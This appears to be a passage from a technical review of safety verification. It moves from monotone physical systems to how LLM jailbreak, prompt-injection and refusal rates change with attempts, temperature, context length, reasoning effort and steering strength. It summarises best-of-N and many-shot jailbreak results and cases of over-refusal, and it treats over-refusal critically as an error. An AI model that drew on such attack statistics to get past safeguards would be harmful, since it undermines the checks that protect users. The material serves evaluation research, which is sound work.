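The monotone method was compared with two that don't assume monotonicity. Fossil 2.0 searches for counterexamples with a solver, and the other samples densely and relies on a limit on how fast the system can change. All three worked on a two-species population model, where the monotone method used nine samples and the others used 1,000 and a million. With three species, neither alternative finished within 12 hours. Neither succeeded on any system in the table, and the dense-sampling method ran out of memory every time.

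Two other monotone networks, a plain network with non-negative weights and a version of Sill's design, failed to produce a certificate within 12 hours for the traffic and population models in the table. Alavi and colleagues conclude only that training didn't find a certificate, not that these designs can't represent one.

They also prove that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with the number of state variables *n*, assuming that the number of boxes doesn't grow with *n* and that *K* and the amount of training have fixed limits. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed. The sample counts in the table all equal *n* + 3*K* + 1, so a large *K* can add more samples than *n* does. For the ribosome model, *K* doubled from 2,500 to 5,000 when *n* doubled from 500 to 1,000.

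These systems are easier to certify than their size suggests. In the oscillator models, the state is each oscillator's phase, its position in its cycle. The task was to learn a controller that keeps every phase below a limit, and the controller can push each oscillator separately. Always pushing every phase down as hard as possible would work. If all the oscillators started at the highest phase among them, they would exert no pull on each other, so the controller would lower them all. By monotonicity, no oscillator can rise above that phase when some start lower.

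In the traffic model, the task was to prove safety for every possible inflow. Here too, if every road starts at a density of 12 and receives the largest inflow, no road is above 12 after one step. All starting densities are at most 5 and the limit is 40, so this one query is enough to prove safety. The learning method did not have the equations that make these shortcuts easy to spot, and it would be more useful for systems that lack them.

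### What the evaluator must already know

The guarantee depends on the system being monotone, which the method assumes without checking. Evidence for monotonicity usually comes from physics, since an evaluator who can only query a simulator would face the problems of monotonicity testing described earlier. The assumption may hold only within limits. The oscillators are monotone as long as their phases stay close together, and the simulator ensures this by cutting off any phase that leaves the range from 0 to π/4. A real oscillator that left that range could behave differently.

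The simulator must also be accurate. If the real road lets fewer cars through than the model does, the certificate does not apply to the road. Finally, the unsafe set must be upward-closed. This condition holds for limits on congestion or drug concentration, but not for a vehicle that has to steer around an obstacle.

### Systems that do not preserve order

Even traffic may not be monotone at a fork. If cars for both exits wait in the same lane, a jam at one exit also holds back cars heading for the other, so more traffic on the first exit can reduce traffic on the second.

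Engineers can still bound such a system by tracking a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The *mixed monotonicity* approach splits each variable's rule into parts that rise and parts that fall with the other variables. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that this turns a system with *n* variables into a monotone one with 2*n*. A single simulation of the larger system then gives a box that contains every state the original could reach.

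The box can be far too large. Take a system that rotates each point (*x*, *y*) by 45 degrees around the origin at every step:

*x*′ = (*x* − *y*)/√2 and *y*′ = (*x* + *y*)/√2.

Suppose *x* and *y* both start between −1 and 1, and each step rotates the point (*x*, *y*) by 45 degrees, so that *x*′ = (*x* − *y*)/√2. The upper limit on *x*′ combines the highest *x* with the lowest *y*, which gives √2, or about 1.41. The calculated limits grow by the same factor at every step and reach 1,024 after 20 steps. Rotation never changes a point's distance from the origin, so neither variable can actually exceed √2.

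The larger system preserves the order of boxes, not of individual states. A larger starting box leads to a larger box later, so this is another case of monotonicity by nesting. This doesn't guarantee that a real run from the heaviest start covers lighter starts, since the highest corner of a later box may be a state that no run reaches.

Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations*, explain that the mixed-monotone method gives the smallest possible box around the states a monotone system can reach, but the box is generally too large for other systems. In one example, the intersection of ten different bounds had an area of 1.71, while the set the system could actually reach had an area of 0.67. Every system they consider has a best way to split its rules, but finding it requires solving an optimization problem,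 which may be impractical.

Sometimes a change of variables restores the order. In another of their examples, *x*₁ changes at the rate *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₂³ + *w*, where *w* is a disturbance, and *x*₂ changes at the rate *x*₁ − *x*₂. Raising *x*₂ can lower the rate of *x*₁, so the system isn't monotone in these variables. If *x*₁ is replaced by the difference *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, then *d* changes at the rate *x*₂³ + *w* and *x*₂ changes at the rate *d*, so the system is monotone in *d* and *x*₂.

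Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But an embedding that gives limits of 1,024 for variables that never exceed 1.41 is unlikely to prove anything useful about safety.

Another approach is to certify the parts of a system separately. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, study systems whose parts are monotone although the whole is not. They learn a certificate for each part and add the certificates together. The sum is valid for the whole system if the connections between the parts meet a certain condition. They used 3,100 samples to certify a network of 50 genes, in which the last gene suppresses the first, in 15 minutes. However, they counted the network as unsafe only when all 50 genes were above 0.8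 at once, so the certificate doesn't rule out a single gene exceeding that level.

### Neural network controllers

When a neural network controls a physical system, the network's output becomes the system's input. If the physical system is monotone and the network's output never falls as the state rises, the combined system is monotone. But a good controller usually pushes back harder as the state rises, so its output falls. The monotone controllers that Alavi and colleagues train can push an oscillator down, but never harder at a higher phase than at a lower one.

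Pushing back doesn't always destroy the order. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, give an example with two variables and a control input *u*:

d*x*₁/d*t* = −2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + *u*.

Without control, the system is monotone and settles at zero. The controller *u* = −3*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ makes it settle faster, but changes the second equation to d*x*₂/d*t* = −2*x*₁ − 5*x*₂. Raising *x*₁ now lowers d*x*₂/d*t*, so the system is no longer monotone. A controller that responds only to *x*₂ would preserve the order.

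This may help explain the reversals in the braking tests, where software decides when to brake.

Mixed monotonicity can bound a system with a neural network controller, but the result depends on how the calculation combines the system and the controller. The simplest way allows any output the controller could produce within the current box. Suppose the box in the example reaches from −*b* to *b* in *x*₂. At the point (0, *b*), the real controller gives −3*b*, but the calculation also allows 3*b*, its output at (0, −*b*). That would push *x*₂ out of the box. This simple method therefore can't certify any box around zero, even though the controller makes the system more stable.

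Jafarpour and colleagues get better results by combining the controller with the system before computing the bounds. In the example, this lets them certify that the system never leaves a box around zero if the box's width is between 0.5 and 2.5 times its height. For a neural network, they use a verifier to find linear functions that lie above and below its output throughout the current box, and substitute these into the system's equations. They used a simpler version of the method to prove that a car with neural network cruise control would keep a safe distance from the car in front. The proof covers five seconds and a narrow range of starting conditions, in which the following car's speed is between 30 and 30.2 meters per second.

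Dividing the starting box into smaller pieces tightens the bound. On a benchmark with two variables, finer division cut the area of the final bound from 0.062 to 0.0099 but raised the computing time from 0.1 to 1.8 seconds. As with other grids, the number of pieces can grow very rapidly as the number of variables increases. The calculation also requires the system's equations and the network's weights.

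## Experiments that vary one input dimension at a time

Researchers measure how a language model responds to harder cases by raising one quantity, such as the number of attacks or the length of a text, keeping the rest of the test the same, and recording how often the model fails. They rely on measurement because nobody has usable equations for this response. For a physical system, an engineer can often tell from the equations whether the system preserves order.

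### From a single pass to a probability

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system draws one at random. A number called the *random seed* determines the draws, and the *sampling temperature* controls how random they are. At temperature *T*, the system raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to one. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the system always picks the most likely one. Answers can still vary slightly at temperature 0, because rounding errors depend on how the computer groups its calculations.

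*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again. The average flip rate was 7.8 percent at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. A single run misclassified 7.6 percent of prompts, and the paper recommends at least ten runs. Most prompts are more stable than these averages suggest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) started with 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, and found between 9 and 144 per model that drew both refusals and compliance.

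Ten runs are too few to detect rare failures. A model that fails on a prompt 1 percent of the time passes all ten runs 90 percent of the time. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

Comparing two cases also takes many runs. Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time on an easy case and 20 percent of the time on a harder one. With one run on each, the model will fail only the easy case 8 percent of the time, which falsely suggests that the easy case is the harder one. An evaluator needs about 200 runs on each case to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the true difference.

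Raising the temperature often makes harmful answers more likely. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models the chance that a prompt draws a harmful answer as

*p* = *e*^(−α − η/*T*),

where α is the part of the model's resistance that temperature doesn't affect and η is the part that it does. With α = 2 and η = 4, *p* is 0.25 percent at temperature 1 and 0.005 percent at temperature 0.5. Biroli fitted the formula at temperature 1 and tested it at four others on 100 prompts. It had between a quarter and an eighth of the error of a version in which temperature affects all of the resistance.

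The formula describes prompts that a model usually refuses. If a model is more likely to comply than refuse, a lower temperature can make it comply more often. For example, if the first token decides between complying and refusing, a 60 percent chance of compliance at temperature 1 rises to 69 percent at temperature 0.5. A pass rate at one temperature therefore doesn't guarantee an equal or better one at a lower temperature.

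### Number of attempts

Many safety tests attack a model repeatedly and count a request as a failure if any attempt draws a harmful answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each jailbreak attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent after 100 attempts and 63 percent after 1,000. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that with *p* = 1 percent, the chance reaches about 60 percent after 90 attempts, although each attempt is no more effective than the first.

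The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds can never fall as *N* grows, because the first 1,000 attempts include the first 100. This holds for any model, even if the attempts aren't independent. An experiment can show how fast the chance rises.

The attack success rate usually rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts from the average success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. Starting from 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards,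 VentureBeat reports 17.8 percent after one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200, when the formula predicts nearly 100 percent. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain the gap in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The formula fits individual requests well, but success rates differ between requests. If a tenth of requests succeed on 10 percent of attempts and the rest never succeed, the average success rate is 1 percent. From that average, the formula predicts that 63 percent of requests will succeed within 100 attempts, but at most 10 percent can. Whenever rates differ, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates the result of repeated attempts.

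The data on jailbreaks came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, who tried up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on 41 percent of requests within 100 attempts and 78 percent within 10,000. For most models, the success rate *S* roughly followed a power law,

−log *S* = *aN*^(−*b*).

Hughes and colleagues predicted the final success rates from only the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, although they consistently underestimated the highest rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears only if enough requests have success rates close to zero. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law because the attack eventually succeeded on every request, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the rise in the success rate.

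Applying the formula to each request separately causes the opposite error. If an attack has a 0.5 percent chance of success, 100 attempts will all fail 61 percent of the time. An evaluator who records the rate as zero will predict no success ever, although the chance of a success within 1,000 attempts is 99 percent. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate the whole distribution of success rates. If a share *H* of requests holds out for *n* attempts, they predict that the share holding out for *N* attempts is

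*H* × (*n*/*N*)ᵃ,

where *a* depends on how many requests are very resistant. If half the requests hold out for 100 attempts and *a* is 0.3, for example, a quarter should hold out for 1,000. Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models with two automated judges. Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100, they had an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the request-by-request formula.

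The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variations of the request were less successful than a trained attack program on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A model's results against the attack that is strongest on the first attempt may therefore understate its risk from repeated attacks.

Biroli disputes that there is a fixed power law. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts, the share of requests for which no attempt had succeeded fell increasingly fast as attempts accumulated. For two Qwen models, Biroli's predictions of that share from 100 attempts were off by a factor of about 1.2, while predictions using Feng and colleagues' distribution were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. All the models were small, and most of the tests added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user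 can't do.

The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will count 63 percent of requests as successes after 1,000 attempts, even if every answer is harmless. In Biroli's main results, the automated judge flagged 4.4 percent of answers, but human reviewers agreed with only 14 percent of the flags they checked. A stricter judge flagged 0.3 percent, and the reviewers agreed with 79 percent of its flags. Biroli's formula extrapolated about as well with either judge, but under the stricter one, up to 43 of 400 requests had no success in 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reviewing every flagged answer themselves.

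Developers also need to forecast failures across many queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce instructions for making a dangerous substance, then used the ten riskiest queries to forecast how risky the worst query in a larger set would be. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. The method assumes users will send the same kinds of query as the evaluator did, and that attackers won't adapt.

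Real attackers do adapt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. When the organizers tested a selection of the attacks, the success rate was close to 100 percent within ten attempts for most models. In another contest, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), successful teams needed an average of 88.9 submissions to get past one type of defense, with a standard deviation of 426.2. The standard deviation would be about 89 if every submission had the same chance of success, so some teams were evidently much better than others, or some tasks much easier.

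Attempts also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that repeating a prompt adds nothing if the model and its defenses always respond the same way, and recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced. A large number of failed attempts may show only that one approach doesn't work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes this point about an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were a random sample of all attacks, they would put the success rate below 0.05 percent with 95 percent confidence, but they can't rule out that a more sophisticated attack would succeed.

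Few developers publish prompt-injection results across the full range of attempt counts. In mid-2026, a VentureBeat comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta found that only Anthropic reported results for more than one attempt count.

### Context length and number of examples

A model's *context* is all the text it takes into account when it answers. Failures aren't guaranteed to rise with context length, even though a longer context contains shorter ones, because the model gives one answer to the whole text instead of a separate answer to each shorter version. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether failures do rise with length.

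In 2024, Anil and colleagues showed that filling a prompt with many examples of unwanted behavior could lead a model to copy it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the attack on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. On arithmetic problems where the examples taught a wrong answer, the attack generally succeeded more often with more examples. On harmful requests, it succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, though a reworded set of requests raised this to as much as 25 percent. Adding examples can also reduce the number of attempts an attack needs. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74 percent success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when they added examples.

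Other kinds of text have more varied effects. *LongSafety* (2025) took 200 instructions with long documents and shortened the documents to different lengths, keeping the passages most relevant to the safety issue. The safety of Llama 3.1 models fell steadily as the documents grew longer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were much less safe with a 500-word document than with none, but changed little at greater lengths. For these two models, a test at 500 words would have predicted the results at greater lengths fairly well, unlike a test with no document.

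*When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools, and found that their refusal rates changed unpredictably as the researchers added padding, rising sharply for some models. Those models may not have become safer, because the agents' performance had also dropped severely by the time the input reached about 100,000 tokens, and some refusals may have come from models that could no longer do the task.

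*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar problem with questions based on a false premise, where the best response is to correct the premise. As the context grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's rate of refusing to answer rose from 0 to 89.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 78.8 percent at 512,000 tokens. Neither model became more likely to accept the false premise, but both became less useful. An evaluator who counted refusals as safe behavior would conclude that longer contexts made the models safer.

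Longer conversations can produce more refusals and more failures together. *SAGE* (2025) simulated conversations with a limit of five, six or seven turns:

| Models | Unsafe, 5 / 6 / 7 turns | Refusals, 5 / 6 / 7 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 2.4% / 3.7% / 3.5% | 49.7% / 49.2% / 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% / 5.5% / 6.2% | 13.8% / 18.5% / 19.7% |
| Mistral family | 8.2% / 9.4% / 9.5% | 15.4% / 14.6% / 15.5% |
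| Phi-3 family | 6.6% / 7.4% / 11.5% | 19.1% / 20.2% / 24.6% |

The overall unsafe rate rose from 5.7 to 7.9 percent, a statistically significant difference. The small drop for Llama 2 between six and seven turns coincided with a jump in refusals, but it could also be due to chance. Phi-3 models often refused early in a conversation and then complied later, so passing an early turn doesn't show that a model will pass the next one. The three lengths tested also provide little evidence about conversations of 50 turns.

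### Reasoning effort

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users or developers can often control how much reasoning they do. If more reasoning always made a model safer, an evaluator could test it at the lowest setting and skip the higher ones.

Zaremba and colleagues found many cases where more reasoning helped. On arithmetic problems and other tasks with clear rules, the attack success rate usually fell toward zero as o1-mini and o1-preview reasoned for longer. They also tested the o1 models on 60 harmful requests, each combined with 35 known jailbreaks. Safety scores, averaged over the worst tenth of responses to each request, rose almost steadily with more reasoning.

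Attack success sometimes rose before it fell as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, a model with very little reasoning often failed to carry out the instruction. With a little more reasoning it complied more often, and with still more it became better at ignoring the attack, so testing only the lowest setting would have missed the worst case. More reasoning also did little to stop an automated attacker that rephrased harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because many rephrased requests no longer clearly broke the rules.

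They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
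| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The drop from 16.8 attempts to 15.6 is probably due to chance. Assuming a constant success rate per attempt, each average would have a standard error of about 3.6. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is more convincing, particularly because both measures changed in the same direction. But 19 percent of the prompts from lower levels still worked at the highest level, so more reasoning reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

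Wu, Xiang and colleagues appear to contradict these results in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). They tested 12 open models with between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning, cutting the reasoning off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. When they judged only the final answers, their results largely matched those of Zaremba and colleagues. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35 to 75 percent, and its ability to keep a secret in its instructions rose from about 60 to 80 percent. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

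The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself. R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of the injected instruction's effects in about 90 percent of cases when the limit was 100 tokens, but in below 20 percent when it was 16,000. For harmful requests, safety rates fell by 20 to 40 percentage points across the models.

This result is close to monotone because a chain of 16,000 tokens includes its first 100. If one forbidden token anywhere in the chain counts as a failure, extending the chain cannot remove that failure. A final answer can improve with more reasoning because it replaces the answer the model would have given earlier. The two papers therefore agree about final answers, and the opposite trend comes from counting a different kind of failure. Which count matters depends on the system. A secret in visible reasoning has already leaked, while a model that mentions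 an injected instruction and then ignores it may have done no harm. Hidden reasoning can also cause harm if the model uses tools before it finishes.

Newer models don't uniformly benefit from more reasoning effort. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested AI agents in a physical environment that runs in real time, with 36 episodes for each model at each effort setting. The model Sol averaged 36.8 collisions at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at high. Another model's average rose from 33.0 at medium effort to 81.2 at high. Longer reasoning may be harmful here because the surroundings keep changing while the model thinks. With so few episodes, Sol's small rise from medium to high could be chance, but the other model's much larger rise is less likely to be. Evaluators can't assume that a model that passes at medium effort will also pass at high effort.

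### Strength of an internal refusal signal

Researchers can also change a model from the inside. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared a model's internal representations of harmful prompts that should lead to refusal with those of harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *r*. While the model is answering, they add a multiple of it to the representation *x*:

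*x*′ = *x* + *sr*.

A larger strength *s* should push the model harder toward refusal. Joad and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They chose prompts so that each model initially made the right decision on exactly half of each group. The results for Gemma 2 9B with a general safety direction were:

| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Correct decisions |
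|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 85% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 69% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

As strength increases, refusal of harmful prompts rises at every step until it reaches 100 percent. Refusing a harmless request is also an error, and these errors rise from strength 10 onward. At strength 100, the model refuses everything and makes no more correct decisions than it did at the start. If safe behavior includes answering harmless questions, safety therefore does not rise monotonically with refusal.

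The improvement at strength 10 may come partly from how the researchers chose the prompts. Half were prompts the model had originally got wrong, and almost any disturbance could correct borderline decisions among them. The later rise in wrongful refusals is too large to explain this way. Joad and colleagues repeated the test with ten other directions, based on different reasons for refusing, such as missing information or a request for professional advice. Accuracy was highest at strength 10 every time.

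Even refusal of harmful prompts doesn't always rise as the signal gets stronger. In another test, the researchers built the signal from individual Llama features found with a sparse autoencoder. With the features for professional advice, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 96 percent at strength 1.0 to 92 percent at 1.1 and 83 percent at 1.2, while the model refused almost every harmless prompt at all three strengths. Joad and colleagues describe the overall trend as monotone, but several of their Llama results have reversals like this one. A very strong signal may disrupt the model so much that its output no longer counts as a refusal.

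### Stated severity and added safety instructions

Little evidence shows how models respond when a researcher makes the same request more severe in small steps. Most studies compare different requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models declined 95 percent of requests about violent crime and 92 percent about sex-related crime, but only 47 percent of requests for specialized advice. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that six models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of 250 harmless prompts and between 70.1 and 95.9 percent of 97 harmful ones. These rates count only written refusals and exclude prompts that a separate filter blocked. For Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked 18.6 percent of the harmful prompts.

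Refusal tends to rise with severity, but the prompts also differ in subject and wording, so the results can't show whether a model that refuses one request would also refuse a more severe version of it. The results also suggest that severity is a poor measure of difficulty. An obviously violent request may be easier for a model to handle correctly than a question about medicine or law, where the right answer depends on details.

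There is even less evidence on safety instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* varied the number of instructions in a prompt, but it studied how well models followed them and how often they made things up, rather than safety. Wu and colleagues told models to ignore any instructions hidden in the data, and credit this for much of the benefit of longer reasoning, but they didn't vary the number of warnings. A proper test would add safety instructions one at a time and measure responses to both harmful and harmless requests, because an instruction that made the model refuse everything would look effective if tested only on harmful ones.

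## Whether models that pass hard tasks also pass easy ones

Researchers have tested the inference from hard cases to easy ones most directly on skills such as arithmetic and programming. These tests measure skill rather than safety, and a model may have one without the other. For example, a model that fails at arithmetic may still reliably refuse dangerous requests. But the inference has the same form in both cases, and its errors are easier to see in skill tests because those have clear right answers.

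### The consistency score

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first direct measurement in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*. They took 732 easy questions from public tests: 298 school math problems that need three steps, 164 programming problems, and 270 writing instructions with one constraint, such as using no commas. GPT-4 drafted harder versions of each question, and human annotators picked the best draft and corrected it. The hard question had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, plus more. For example, the easy question might say that John has two houses with three bedrooms each and ask for the number of bedrooms. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows.

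Let *a*ᵢ be the chance that a model solves the easy question in pair *i*, and *b*ᵢ the chance that it solves the hard one. The *consistency score* is

Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / Σ *b*ᵢ.

The consistency score is the chance that the model solves the easy question in a pair, given that it solved the hard one in a separate attempt. Pairs count for more when the model often solves their hard question. Suppose there are two pairs. In the first, the model always solves the easy question and solves the hard one 90 percent of the time. In the second, the rates are 50 and 10 percent. The average success rate on easy questions is 75 percent, but the consistency score is 95 percent.

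| Model | Code: easy questions solved | Code: consistency | Math: easy questions solved | Math: consistency | Average consistency, all three subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.5% | 88.1% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 81.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% | 86.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 34.5% | 74.7% | 70.5% | 83.7% | 79.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.9% | 63.1% | 34.3% | 57.9% | 65.5% |

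All 19 models did better on the easy questions than on the hard ones in every subject, but this pattern was less consistent within individual pairs of easy and hard questions. GPT-4 Turbo, which had the highest average score, failed the easy question in about 8 percent of the pairs where it solved the hard one.

The table also shows that solving a hard problem is most informative about weak models. Llama 2 7B solved 15 percent of easy programming problems overall, but 63 percent of those whose matching hard problem it had solved. For GPT-4 Turbo in math, the rates were 96.2 and 96.8 percent, so its success on a hard problem added almost no information about the easy one.

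A score below 100 percent doesn't prove that any pair is out of order. Suppose one model solves every easy question 90 percent of the time and every hard question 80 percent of the time. Its score is 90 percent, although it is more likely to solve the easy question in every pair. Another model solves every hard question but always fails the same tenth of the easy ones. It also scores 90 percent, but in a tenth of its pairs it is more likely to solve the hard question. A majority vote over several attempts would remove most of the first model's errors, because they are random, but more attempts wouldn't help the second model, which fails the same questions every time.

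Yang and colleagues considered measuring the share of pairs in which a model is more likely to solve the easy question, which would separate these two models. They dropped this measure because it takes too many samples when the model's chances of solving the two questions are close. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a 90 percent success rate from an 85 percent one, an evaluator needs nearly 700 attempts at each question, and Yang and colleagues made at most 20. They found some pairs in which GPT-4 seemed more likely to solve the hard question. In one, GPT-4 reached the right answer to the easy question but then took an unnecessary extra step that made its final answer wrong.

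Two features of the study probably inflate the scores. For the larger models, the researchers sampled three answers and stopped if any was right. Otherwise they continued until the first right answer or the twentieth attempt. This rule overstates low success rates. For example, it gives an average estimate of 18 percent for a question that a model solves 10 percent of the time. The easy questions also came from public datasets that the models may have seen in training, while the hard ones were new.

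### Errors at every level of difficulty

A larger study from the same year, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), compared models with human expectations. It tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and 12 from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data.

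To rate difficulty, the researchers chose a measurable feature of each task that matched what people find hard. For addition it was the number of times a digit has to be carried, and for anagrams the number of letters. They then asked people how likely a person would be to fail, and used the answers to convert each feature to a common scale from 0 to 100. On this scale, adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of about 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word about 97.

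Models generally got fewer answers right as difficulty rose, so human expectations were a useful guide to average performance. But across the tasks, models made errors at every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60 percent of answers right at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. GPT-4 came closest to avoiding errors on science questions, where its results were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

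These results are for groups of questions, so they don't show how many reversals there were. A model that fails 5 percent of the time on every easy question and 50 percent of the time on every hard one has no error-free level, even though its failure rate rises with difficulty. The study does rule out the stronger claim that a model that does well on hard questions can be trusted completely on easy ones.

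None of the 32 models was a reasoning model. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published examples from four newer systems. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy." A Universitat Politècnica de València press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, also reports that the problems persisted in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

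### Reversals in newer models

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The question is whether they can all end up the same color. Proving that they can't takes some mathematics. In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

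All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91 of the 97 originals (93.8 percent) and 61 of the easy versions (62.9 percent), so in at least 30 pairs it solved the original and failed the easy version. The same subtraction gives at least 54 such pairs for GPT-4o and at least 13 for o3.

The models likely failed because they had memorized the original puzzles, which appear all over the internet. They often repeated parts of the original solutions. In 22 of 97 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to that of the original puzzle. To check this explanation, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting and the same logic. For instance, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams.

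| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better in the new setting, which supports the explanation. The evidence about o3 is mixed. The model shows no drop in this table, but it missed about 17 of the 64 originals here and only 12 of all 97 in the first comparison. The two comparisons must have used different answers or different grading, so o3's 13 reversals are less certain than Gemini's 30.

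Malek and colleagues also generated tasks whose length they could control. On four-option questions about logic formulas with up to 16 variables, o1's accuracy fell from 100 percent at a depth of four to 73 percent at eight and 35 percent at 12. On a related task, finding the negation of a formula, DeepSeek R1 did better at greater depth when the formulas used single letters, scoring 15 percent at a depth of four and 82 percent at 12. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the 15 percent score may reflect a problem with the format of its answers.

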